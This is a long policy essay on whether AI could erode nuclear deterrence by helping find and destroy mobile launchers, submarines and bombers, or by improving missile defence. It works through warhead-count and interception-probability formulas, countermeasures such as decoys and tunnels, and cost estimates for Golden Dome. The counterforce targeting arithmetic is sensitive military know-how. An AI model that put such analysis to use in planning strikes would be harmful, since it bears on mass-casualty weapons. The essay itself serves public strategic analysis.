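Winter-Levy and Lalwani reached much the same conclusion as Fearon in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and discussed it with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They think deterrence will probably hold because the attacker needs to be almost 100 per cent certain, while the defender often needs only cheap countermeasures and does not have to match the attacker's AI. Lalwani asked whether a president told that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and be sure enough to attack.

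How certain the attacker must be depends on how much retaliation it would accept. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. The other school, which has long influenced American policy, favours damage limitation and sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, leaned towards the second view and contrasted an attack by 300 weapons with one by five. Winter-Levy said that no technical fact could settle how much damage is unacceptable.

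Fearon accepts that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect, at least until the rival adapted. He still doubts many leaders would plan a first strike on that basis. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

The argument is much weaker for conventional weapons, because three missiles out of 300 would rarely change the outcome of a war. Fearon thinks states can protect conventional missiles in the same ways as nuclear ones. But he says better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He adds that the result might depend on whether the defender had time to adapt.

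### If AI improves very quickly

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make their largest concession about time, which also matters for nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy said the critical question was whether one state's AI would produce military advantages faster than its rivals could adapt. If it did, there could be dangerous "windows" in which a rival's weapons were vulnerable. This could happen if AI went from below human level to far above it within months, or if the rival's government was slow. Lalwani said that very fast progress could "really change the calculus" on deterrence.

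The most worrying case is that a state gets better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. A rival that would notice new sensors or interceptors might not notice a sudden, large improvement in the software used to find its launchers in old and new satellite images, so it might see no reason to move the launchers more often.

Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then. Armed forces take a long time to test new technology and change their plans, and leaders would still hesitate to gamble on it. Fast progress would also leave the attacker less time to find flaws in its system. It might lose its chance if it waited to test the system properly, but if it acted at once, it would be risking its cities on software it had used for only a few weeks.

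## Finding and destroying launchers, submarines and bombers before they are used

To destroy a weapon on the ground or at sea, an attacker must know where it will be when the attacking missile arrives. Silos never move, and bombers stay at known bases until they take off. A mobile launcher's last known position may be out of date within minutes, and the attacker may never have known a submarine's position.

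Better accuracy has already removed much of the protection that silos once had. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining both hardening and hiding as ways to protect nuclear forces. Their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. In 1985 an attacker would have needed about 25 such warheads for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo. Two modern warheads have a 99 per cent chance, provided that misses are independent, so 400 warheads aimed at 200 silos would leave about two intact. The owner can still launch its missiles on warning, but it cannot rely on the silos to protect them.

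### Finding a mobile launcher

Satellites photograph the ground much more often than they used to. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a commercial fleet of 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a chosen target about six times a day at a resolution of half a metre. Its owner, Planet, plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. A SkySat costs less than $5 million to build, whereas a French imaging satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million and had a resolution of only ten metres.

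Radar satellites send out their own pulses and form images from the echoes, so unlike satellites that take photographs, they work at night and through cloud. Older ones could not image moving vehicles, but Pimpale writes that even commercial ones can now image moving objects the size of a truck, and that a radar satellite passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. The United States used to fly a radar aircraft that could tell tanks from trucks, and he infers that the satellites due to replace it will be able to do this too. Telling a launcher from a decoy built to resemble it would be harder.

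Radio signals can also help locate mobile missiles. A long-range mobile missile travels with a command vehicle, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that an eavesdropper may be able to locate the convoy from the messages between these vehicles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) adds that most countries keep the launch crew and the warhead crew apart for safety, which adds vehicles and messages. It also suggests that hacked security cameras and mobile phones could help track the convoys.

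Satellites that detect radio signals can locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. An attacker that can read the message may locate it much more precisely. If a crew reports that it has reached "Location XYZ", and the attacker knows which clearing that is, it has the crew's exact position. But the attacker must first break the code and map the sites through years of watching.

How well the United States did this in the Cold War is still secret. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme against Soviet mobile targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Censors removed two pages of the history on the agency's contribution. Long and Green infer real success from fragments of evidence, including a Russian officer's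 statement that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of Soviet rail-mobile missiles. This evidence is thin, because the officer was relying on Western press reports. Even a programme that met its target could have left a quarter to a half of the missiles, which would have limited the damage but fallen well short of a splendid strike.

AI would mostly save analysts time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through. China shows its launchers in parades, so a program could learn what they look like from plenty of pictures. But a launcher under netting in a forest looks rather different, and pictures of that are presumably much rarer.

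### How many warheads an old sighting costs

In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. The size of that area depends on how old the last sighting is. A launcher that has been driving at speed v for a time t lies somewhere within a circle of radius vt, which has an area of π(vt)². A warhead that destroys launchers out to a distance R covers an area of πR². Dividing the first area by the second gives the number of warheads needed:

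N ≈ (vt/R)²

The table assumes a launcher that drives at 30 km/h and a warhead that destroys it within 3 km.

| Time from last sighting to explosion | Distance driven | Warheads needed in open country | Warheads needed if it stays on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 120 km | 1,600 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 30 km | 100 | 10 |
| 48 minutes | 24 km | 64 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 25 | 5 |
| 12 minutes | 6 km | 4 | 2 |

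The average gap between SkySat passes is four hours, and it would fall to 48 minutes at 30 passes a day. The open-country figures are minimums, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. The attacker would need seven warheads to cover the 12-minute circle completely.

The delay includes the missile's flight time. A land-based missile takes nearly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, so even an attacker that tracked a launcher perfectly until firing at it would need about 25 warheads to destroy it, unless the attacker could correct the missile's aim in flight. With a submarine-launched missile that arrived in ten minutes, it would need about three. Choosing new targets adds to the delay. Long and Green report that an American analysis in 1988 found a way to retarget ten silo missiles in just under 12 minutes. With a 30-minute flight, the total delay would be 42 minutes,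 and the attacker would need 49 warheads per launcher. The Air Force introduced faster retargeting equipment in the 1990s.

The number of warheads needed rises with the square of both the delay and the launcher's speed, so AI that halved the delay would cut the number to a quarter, while a launcher that drove twice as fast would quadruple it. Any error in the launcher's original position adds to the radius. If the attacker knew only that the launcher had been within 3 km of some point 12 minutes earlier, the radius would be 9 km and the attacker would need nine warheads instead of four.

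Mobile launchers are much easier to destroy if they have to stay on roads. A Soviet SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher and could use only certain roads. If a launcher moves at speed v along a single road, then at time t after it was sighted it could be anywhere on a stretch of length 2vt. A warhead with lethal radius R covers 2R of that road, so the attacker needs only vt/R warheads. Junctions raise the number. At a crossroads with four exits, a one-hour-old sighting would require 20 warheads instead of ten. Rough country keeps launchers on the roads, but steep valleys can also hide them from radar satellites, which look sideways.

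Decoys multiply the number of warheads an attacker needs. An attacker that found 100 launchers within 12 minutes would need 400 warheads to destroy them in open country. If each launcher had nine decoys that the attacker could not distinguish from it, the attacker would need 4,000 warheads, more than twice as many as the United States has deployed. However, the decoys would have to move and behave like launchers, which takes crews, fuel and money.

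### Whether the tracking would hold

Thomas MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the fullest published test of radar tracking. MacDonald designed several sets of satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how often each set would detect a launcher. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about a launcher's position grew, and simulated attacks on an equal and a weaker rival, using warheads to cover the area where the launcher could be. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars.

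If 50 satellites were enough, each would cost several billion dollars, so cheap automated production could matter most by lowering that price. Pimpale thinks the United States and China could each build continuous radar coverage by 2030 with existing technology. But MacDonald's conclusion does not depend on the price. He judged that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less secure, because he found that several countermeasures were cheap or already available.

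*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argued that other researchers had underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assumed the crews would operate badly. A crew's simplest tactic is to hide while a satellite passes and drive before the next one arrives, which it can schedule because orbits are predictable. With 25 minutes between passes, a launcher can travel about 12 km to its next shelter. An attacker can shorten these gaps by adding satellites, or cheap dummies that the crew must also hide from, until there is no time left to drive.

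The rival then has to cover its roads. Pimpale describes how this contest might go:

- Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, but optical satellites can see through it.
- Opaque cloth over the mesh blocks optical satellites, but exhaust gas still escapes. Laser satellites might detect it, although nobody has yet built one sensitive enough to pick out a single truck.
- The rival could seal the tunnels and filter the exhaust, or run the launchers on electricity, both of which would be expensive.

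He thinks the rival could put up the mesh and deploy decoys within months. Until then its launchers would be exposed, which is one reason a state might keep a new tracking ability secret.

Pimpale suggests covering roads with a few hundred miles of tunnel on closed government land, but the road formula implies that an attacker could destroy the launchers in a network of that size without locating them. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 km on either side covers 6 km of road, so about 80 warheads would cover 300 miles (480 km). A rival with 100 launchers would need a far longer network or much stronger tunnels. Pimpale compares the result with the shelters that the United States planned for its MX missile and then abandoned. He counts it as a partial success for the attacker because the rival has to turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one.

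MacDonald disagrees with Lieber and Press less than it may seem. According to the Belfer Center summary, finding mobile forces is still a major challenge and states can deploy survivable weapons, but hiding is getting harder and weaker states with small arsenals will struggle most. MacDonald's cheap countermeasures are a good response for a rival that watches the sky and drills its crews, but one that does neither may not have the months it needs to prepare.

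### Launcher hunts in war

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties, or individual aircraft flights, against the launchers. Aircrews reported dozens of kills, but investigators could not confirm that any mobile launcher had been destroyed.

Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. The coalition had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war. Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. The Scud weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, and coalition aircraft took few risks because the Scuds carried conventional warheads. The coalition also used conventional bombs. If each bomb destroys a launcher within 30 metres, it would take 40,000 bombs to cover everywhere a launcher could have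 driven in the 12 minutes since it was sighted. An attacker without nuclear weapons therefore has to see the launcher almost at the moment of the strike.

The point about mapping has some support from the 2006 war in Lebanon, when Israel destroyed most of Hizballah's longest-range rockets on the first day but failed to stop the smaller ones. The point about radio is weaker, because landlines and couriers worked for Iraq and a nuclear state could use them too. Long and Green reply that this would slow the state's orders and tie its launchers to known places, but a state that feared losing its whole force might accept those drawbacks.

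Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. It had prepared for years, and its aircraft and drones soon operated freely over western Iran. The Israeli military said it had put about half of Iran's launchers out of action, or more than 200 of roughly 400. That figure is Israel's own and is not a count of confirmed wrecks. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over twelve days and was still firing on the last morning. Its salvos became smaller, which could reflect lost launchers, crews staying under cover or leaders saving missiles.

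There is little public evidence about AI's part in the campaign. Israeli officials have described using AI to sort intelligence as they chose targets, which is a different task from spotting a launcher after it has left its base. It is also unclear from their descriptions how many launchers people would have missed without AI.

Attackers have gone from no confirmed launcher kills to claiming half of an enemy's launchers, which is good evidence that launchers have become easier to hunt, at least for an air force that controls the sky. Russia and China both have strong air defences, so this is poor evidence that either could lose all of its launchers. Destroying half would be a major success in a conventional war, but a nuclear state with the other half left would still have its deterrent.

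### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by listening, which is called passive sonar. In deep water, sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound bends towards the slow layer in between and becomes trapped there, so it can travel hundreds of miles. During the Cold War, the US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS to exploit this.

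Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. SOSUS gave their rough positions, and aircraft or quiet American attack submarines then closed in. Some American submarines followed a Soviet boat for its entire patrol. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times.

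In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The Soviet navy could protect them there, and the sea was too shallow for SOSUS to detect them at long range. The US Navy adapted by towing long strings of microphones behind ships and developing sensors it could lay at short notice. It also reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables, which revealed patrol schedules and tactics. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

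This is the best historical evidence that missile submarines can be vulnerable. At the time, well-informed civilian experts thought it inconceivable that a whole fleet could be covertly trailed. Accounts differ on how complete the success was. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine in some periods. Long and Green write more cautiously that many in the navy felt able to target a substantial portion of them, and they take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. Nobody had to sink the submarines all at once, so this confidence was never tested.

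The United States also benefited from Soviet submarines being noisy and having to pass through narrow waters, advantages it may not have again. Its current tracking ability is classified, but Pimpale's informed guess is that it can probably no longer track every Russian or Chinese submarine. He cites a retired senior naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines once a crisis began, even though these are widely thought to be noisier than Russia's.

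### Other ways to find a submarine

Machine learning can pick out somewhat fainter patterns from the noise of the sea, whereas better microphones do not help much against submarines that are quieter than that noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez compared quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar gave a real improvement. He judged that improvement incremental, and saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable today.

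Active sonar sends out a sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect a silent submarine. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 km, though the exact figures are secret. At 100 km, one ship covers about 31,000 square kilometres, and watching ten million square kilometres of ocean would take about 320 ships. At 50 km it would take nearly 1,300. The sound also reveals where the searching ship is. AI could filter noise from the echoes and extend the range somewhat, but such a fleet would be affordable only if the range increased a lot.

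Conventional magnetic detectors can find submarines from a few hundred metres away. The signal falls with the cube of distance, so a detector must be a thousand times more sensitive to work ten times farther away. In 2017 China developed a superconducting detector that, according to Pimpale, could find a submarine from 6 km away. An aircraft carrying this detector at 400 km/h would search 4,800 square kilometres an hour and need about 87 days to cover ten million square kilometres. The detector would therefore be useful once something else had narrowed the search area. AI could help filter out other magnetic disturbances and combine readings from many detectors.

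A satellite can search much faster. A moving submarine displaces and warms the water around it, and radar may detect the resulting pattern on the surface. The pattern is strongest when the submarine is shallow or fast, so this method threatens Russian and Chinese submarines in shallow home waters more than American ones in the deep ocean. Submarines can respond by going deeper and slowing down. AI might quickly improve the software that recognises these patterns.

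Laser satellites, which time the light reflected from under the water, may eventually reach greater depths. China is working on one that would reach 500 metres. It would still need clear skies, and neither lasers nor radar can detect a submarine under sea ice. Pimpale points out that an attacker can wait for a clear day, but it would need clear skies over every submarine at once. If five submarines are in separate areas, each clear on 30 per cent of days, all five areas will be clear on about one day in 400, and the attacker would have to be ready to strike that day.

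Underwater drones could find submarines or follow them. Smaller drones are harder to notice, but their sensors are less sensitive and sit closer to the noise of their own engines. Diesel engines give long range but are loud, and Pimpale thinks small nuclear power sources might take a year or more to develop. Better AI would mainly let the drones work without instructions, deciding for themselves how to keep up with a submarine trying to lose them. A submarine can lead a follower past friendly sensors or warships, a tactic the Soviet navy called "delousing".

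Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can stop. They also pass through detectors, which makes them hard to detect. He cites a newly demonstrated method that might make detectors ten thousand times more sensitive. Since the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of distance, that would increase the range only a hundredfold. The larger gains he hopes for depend on quantum effects that may not be physically possible.

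### Combining the clues

AI might help most by combining evidence from different sensors, because a weak clue from one may become convincing when another supports it. The sea is very large and contains few submarines, so even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose five submarines are hiding in an area divided into 100,000 squares, and a sensor always detects a submarine but also raises a false alarm in one empty square in a thousand. It would report about 105 contacts, about 100 of them false. A second sensor with the same performance would remove nearly all of the false contacts if its false alarms were unrelated to the first's.

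That is a good argument for combining sensors, but it also shows that a rival can defeat the combination by making false alarms coincide. A decoy that played recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker and carried metal to disturb a magnetic detector would set off both sensors together, which the attacker did not expect to happen by chance. The computational limits that Geist describes may make it harder to tell such decoys from real submarines.

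Stefanick (2025) distinguishes tactical anti-submarine warfare, which protects ships and land targets from attack submarines, from strategic anti-submarine warfare, which aims to disarm a rival by finding all its missile submarines. Most navies have built their equipment for the tactical task, in which driving one submarine away can be enough to protect a convoy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Stefanick works through the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Pimpale reports that Stefanick expects both submarines and the forces hunting them to improve, but submarines to gain more.

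Pimpale replies that this need not hold if one side's AI is far ahead. He expects sensors, software and drones to improve much faster than submarines, which would take at least five to seven years to replace even with very advanced AI. He estimates that a leading state could build the surveillance it needed in two to four years. But a rival could use decoys, escorts and different patrol routes long before it had new submarines, so the time needed to build them overstates how long it would take to respond. Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger case about technology that can be foreseen now. Their work is a weaker guide to what would happen if AI changed the pace of research, though Pimpale himself writes that no known method would be decisive on its own.

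### Why one missed submarine matters

An attacker that misses one mobile launcher usually leaves the rival with one missile, but missing a submarine leaves the rival with every missile on board. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, though most carry far fewer. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each, the attacker would find all ten only 60 per cent of the time. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, it would miss at least one about one time in ten.

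An attacker would also need either very recent sightings of submarines or something following each one, because the area a submarine could have reached grows quickly after it is seen. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 km). If the submarine travels at 10 km/h, the attacker would need about eight depth charges for a sighting one hour old and more than 4,400 for one a day old, based on the search formula. A rival that noticed its submarines being followed would probably take it as a serious threat and send more to sea.

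Pimpale thinks an attacker might accept missing a few submarines. A submarine reveals its position when it fires, and a nuclear weapon already in orbit might destroy it within minutes, after it had launched only one or two missiles. This would be difficult because the attacker would need such a weapon within reach of every place a missed submarine might be. Each missile could also carry several warheads, so the plan works only if interceptors can stop those already launched.

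### Bombers on the ground

Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 showed that destroying parked bombers may take little technology. Ukraine said it used 117 small drones, hidden in trucks and launched from near the bases. The aircraft were easy to find because they stood in the open at known airfields.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers at more than one base. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their radio link used AI to continue along a planned route. If so, AI helped complete the attack, but the decisive steps, smuggling the drones into Russia and getting them close to the runways, depended on people and took more than a year to prepare.

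The attack suggests that a state can lose valuable nuclear-capable aircraft in an afternoon to weapons that cost a tiny fraction as much. But it left most of Russia's bombers intact and did not damage its submarines or silos. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though it might have responded differently to an attempt to destroy the whole force.

A rival can protect bombers by dispersing them, building shelters or keeping some ready to take off. Once airborne, they are hard to destroy with a barrage. Ten minutes after take-off, a bomber flying at 800 km/h could be anywhere within 133 km of its airfield. Even if each nuclear explosion destroyed aircraft within 10 km, the attacker would need nearly 180 explosions to cover the area where one bomber could be. The bombers would still have to receive an order and get past air defences.

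## Intercepting missiles, drones and aircraft in flight

An attacker that fails to destroy a submarine or a few mobile launchers can still escape retaliation if it shoots down everything they fire. Long-range ballistic missiles are the hardest weapons to stop. They fly for about half an hour, in three phases.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defender | What hurts the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
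| Boost: the engines are burning | 3 to 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads and decoys are still on board | Interceptors must already be close to the launch point |
| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | About 20 minutes | There is more time, and one base can cover a whole country | Light decoys follow the same path as heavy warheads |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the air | Under 30 seconds | Air resistance slows the decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

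Each battery of terminal interceptors can defend only a small area. If an interceptor averages 2 km a second and has 25 seconds to fly, it can reach targets within 50 km, so covering the 8 million square kilometres of the contiguous United States would take more than 1,000 batteries. Better software cannot reduce that number much, because the interceptor still has to fly the distance.

### What AI can add at each step

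In every phase the defender has to detect the missile, track it, pick out the warheads and guide an interceptor into them.

Infrared satellites detect a launch from the heat of the exhaust, but cloud can hide a missile at first. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) cites a 2003 study that assumed satellites would see a missile only once it reached 7 km. A solid-fuel missile takes about 30 seconds to climb that high and a liquid-fuel one about 45. The study allowed another 15 to 20 seconds to work out where the missile was going. AI could shorten this second delay, but shortening the first would require better sensors.

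Tracking a warhead in space is fairly easy because gravity fixes its path. AI would help most when hundreds of objects are in flight and the computer has to match each radar echo to an object. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to track because they steer through the upper atmosphere, so any predicted path is soon out of date. They are also heavy. Pimpale notes that Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three glide vehicles.

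Telling warheads from decoys is the main difficulty in midcourse. A balloon and a warhead fall at the same speed in a vacuum, so the defender has to look for small differences in how they wobble, cool or reflect radar. Machine learning is good at finding such differences, but the attacker can remove many of them by putting the warhead inside a balloon too. The defender would also have to train its software on guesses about decoys it may never have seen in flight.

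A laser could give the software new data for telling decoys from warheads. Pimpale describes firing a pulse that boils a little material off an object's surface. The vapour pushes a light decoy slightly off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. This takes much less energy than destroying the warhead, and he thinks it is the best use of lasers in missile defence.

In the last seconds before impact, most modern interceptors release a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into the target. At a closing speed of 10 km a second, the gap shrinks by 100 metres every hundredth of a second, so faster image processing would improve the aim. Pimpale thinks AI could help a lot here because developers can test kill vehicles fairly cheaply. But the vehicle's fuel limits how far it can correct its course, so one that has chased a decoy may be unable to reach the warhead.

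### How many warheads leak through

If a defender fires k interceptors at a warhead, each destroys it with probability p, and their failures are independent, the warhead gets through with probability (1 − p)^k.

The United States has one system built to stop intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. According to Pimpale, it has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If four were fired at one warhead, the chance that all would miss is 0.45^4, or about 4 per cent. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors could cover 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959^11, or about 63 per cent.

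| Warheads | Shots at each | Expected to get through | Chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | Fewer than 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 11 | 4 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 22 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 44 | 1 | 20 | Practically zero |

The number of interceptors matches the Pentagon's figure of 44 in Alaska and California. The Pentagon plans to add 20 of a newer type from about 2028. The 55 per cent kill probability is less certain because the Pentagon does not publish one, but it is close to the system's success rate in intercept tests, which is 55 to 60 per cent depending on which tests are included. Crews in those tests knew an attack was coming, so the rate in a surprise attack with unfamiliar decoys could be much lower. In 2017 Donald Trump claimed a 97 per cent success rate, which is roughly the chance of destroying a single warhead with four shots.

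The defender could save interceptors by waiting to see whether each shot hit before firing the next. If each shot had a 55 per cent chance of hitting and the defender fired up to four per warhead, it would use about 1.7 interceptors per warhead on average. Its 44 interceptors would then cover about 25 warheads, instead of the 11 they would cover if it always fired four. AI could help by quickly judging whether a shot had hit, but there may be time for only two rounds of shots before the warheads arrive.

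Defenders would need far more accurate interceptors, and many more of them, to stop the weapons from one submarine. An American boat carries about 90 warheads. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, as today, the defender would have to fire ten at each warhead, or 900 in total, for a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all. If AI raised the success rate to 80 per cent, the defender would need five for each warhead, or 450 in total.

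These figures assume that the shots fail independently. But a decoy that fools one kill vehicle may fool all the others of the same design, and then firing more of them would not help.

Decoys are a major reason physicists doubt that the present system would work. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, examined current and proposed defences against nuclear-armed North Korean missiles. These are a far smaller threat than Russia's or China's, according to *Strategic Missile Defence* (VCDNP, 2025), a Vienna research centre's account of a talk by one of the study's co-chairs. The study concluded that for the next 15 years the midcourse system could not be relied on against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

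Laura Grego, another co-chair, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised American missile defence. Its assessment, *Golden Dome*, relies on the study, so the two are not independent. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition's similar conclusion (Breaking Defense, *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats*, 2022).

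The study's timetable could be too long if AI speeds up research tenfold, since 15 years of progress might then take 18 months. Faster research would do less to solve the problem of decoys, because the rival can keep changing them after the defender has built its system.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of range

Destroying a missile during boost would avoid the decoy problem and remove all its warheads at once. But the interceptor has to be near the launch point, which is usually deep inside the enemy's country. Even fighter aircraft would have to fly close to or inside the enemy's airspace, according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review*. This is why planners want interceptors in orbit.

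But satellites in low orbit cannot stay above one place, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to help. Stein and colleagues estimate how many a defender would need with a model from 1990. A simplified version is:

N ≈ 4n sin L × (E/R)²

Here n is the number of missiles launched together, L is the northernmost latitude the defender wants to cover and E is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. R is how far an interceptor can fly before the missile's engines stop. It equals the interceptor's speed multiplied by the difference between the burn time and the delay before firing. The satellites are spread over a band of area 4πE² sin L, and only those within a circle of area πR² can reach the missile. Dividing the first area by the second gives the number of satellites in orbit for each one in range.

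The table applies this to four missiles launched together from a North Korean base, with interceptors that fly at 4 km a second.

| Missile's burn time | Delay before firing | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 seconds | 30 seconds | 1,036 km | 410 |
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 640 km | 1,100 |
| 100 seconds | 45 seconds | 220 km | 9,100 |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 280 km | 5,600 |
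| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 340 km | 3,800 |

North Korea's Hwasong-15 has the longest burn time. The shortest is for a hypothetical missile that North Korea may not be able to build yet. For that missile and a 30-second delay, Stein and colleagues also calculate a figure of more than 5,000 interceptors. Each figure assumes one interceptor per missile, so firing two at each would double it.

AI could cut the delay from 30 seconds to 15, which would reduce the number of interceptors needed by about a third. But a rival could multiply that number by five by replacing a missile that burns for 190 seconds with one that burns for 100. The new missile would carry a smaller payload, but the rival would still have the advantage because the defender has so little delay left to remove.

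A 15-second delay also leaves practically no time for a person to decide whether to fire. An automated system might fire at a civilian space launch, and a rival could use up the defender's interceptors by launching cheap rockets that imitate a missile's exhaust.

Stopping missiles from China's silos would require far more interceptors. The field at Hami has 110 silos within about 25 km of its centre. If China launched all 110 missiles together and each burned for 190 seconds, the same method gives about 27,000 interceptors. Stein and colleagues find that thousands would be needed even under very favourable assumptions.

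Faster interceptors would require fewer satellites but much more fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that an interceptor reaching 9.9 km a second would weigh nearly 20 tons.

Intercepting a missile late is less useful because its upper stage starts releasing warheads soon after the engines stop. Stein and colleagues describe an interception of an old Soviet SS-18 that has already released nine of its ten warheads, which the defender could record as a success. Hitting a missile too early in its burn is also a problem, because the warhead may survive and fall on a country along the route.

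### The price of 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale thinks AI could bring the cost of his 100,000 orbiting interceptors down to around $20 billion. Each one-ton satellite would cost $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, at $100 a kilogram.

*CBO*'s May 2026 estimate, summarised in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, puts the average cost of an interceptor in orbit at $22 million, 110 times Pimpale's figure. Launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the total, so cheaper rockets alone would not bring the cost down to Pimpale's figure. Atmospheric drag brings the satellites down after about five years, so the owner has to replace a fifth of them every year.

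| Price of each interceptor in orbit | Cost of 100,000 | Replacements each year |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $2.2 million (a tenth of CBO's figure) | $220 billion | $44 billion |
| $22 million (CBO) | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |

Pimpale bases his cost estimate for interceptors on a 1988 figure for Brilliant Pebbles, a cancelled American plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. That figure is roughly $1 million per interceptor in today's money, and he assumes that mass production and AI would cut it by 90%, to about $100,000. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million per interceptor, which they call a best case for the defender. They note that the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor the US Navy already buys, costs $27 million to $30 million.

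Pimpale's price is probably too low, but he may also overestimate how many interceptors are needed. He assumes 10,000 in orbit for every missile launched from one place. CBO estimates that 7,800 in orbit would keep 20 within range, or one in every 390. At that ratio, firing two interceptors at each of 16 missiles from a submarine would require about 12,500 in orbit. These would cost $27 billion at a tenth of CBO's price, so the plan could be feasible even if AI saved far less than Pimpale hopes. More interceptors would be needed if the missiles burned out faster than those in CBO's estimate.

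Missiles launched from submarines are still hard to intercept because submarines can fire them quickly. Pimpale assumes a submarine fires about one missile a minute. In that time, satellites in low orbit move some 460 km and partly refill the gap left by those already used. But in 1991 a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes. The defender would have to stop most of such a salvo with the satellites that were overhead when it began.

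### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the United States from missile attacks by major powers as well as smaller states. The design combines missile-tracking satellites, interceptors on the ground and in orbit, and an automated command network.

The programme's first goal is much narrower than the order's. In September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, said that the first stage would defend against a small "rogue nation" attack or a surprise strike on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to finish this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new sensors and lasers or other directed-energy weapons.

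Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that meets the requirements of Trump's order. Neither figure disproves the other, because they cover different periods and CBO had to create its own design after the Pentagon would not share the real one. Even in CBO's much more expensive design, the orbiting interceptors could engage only ten intercontinental missiles at once, and CBO says a large Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system.

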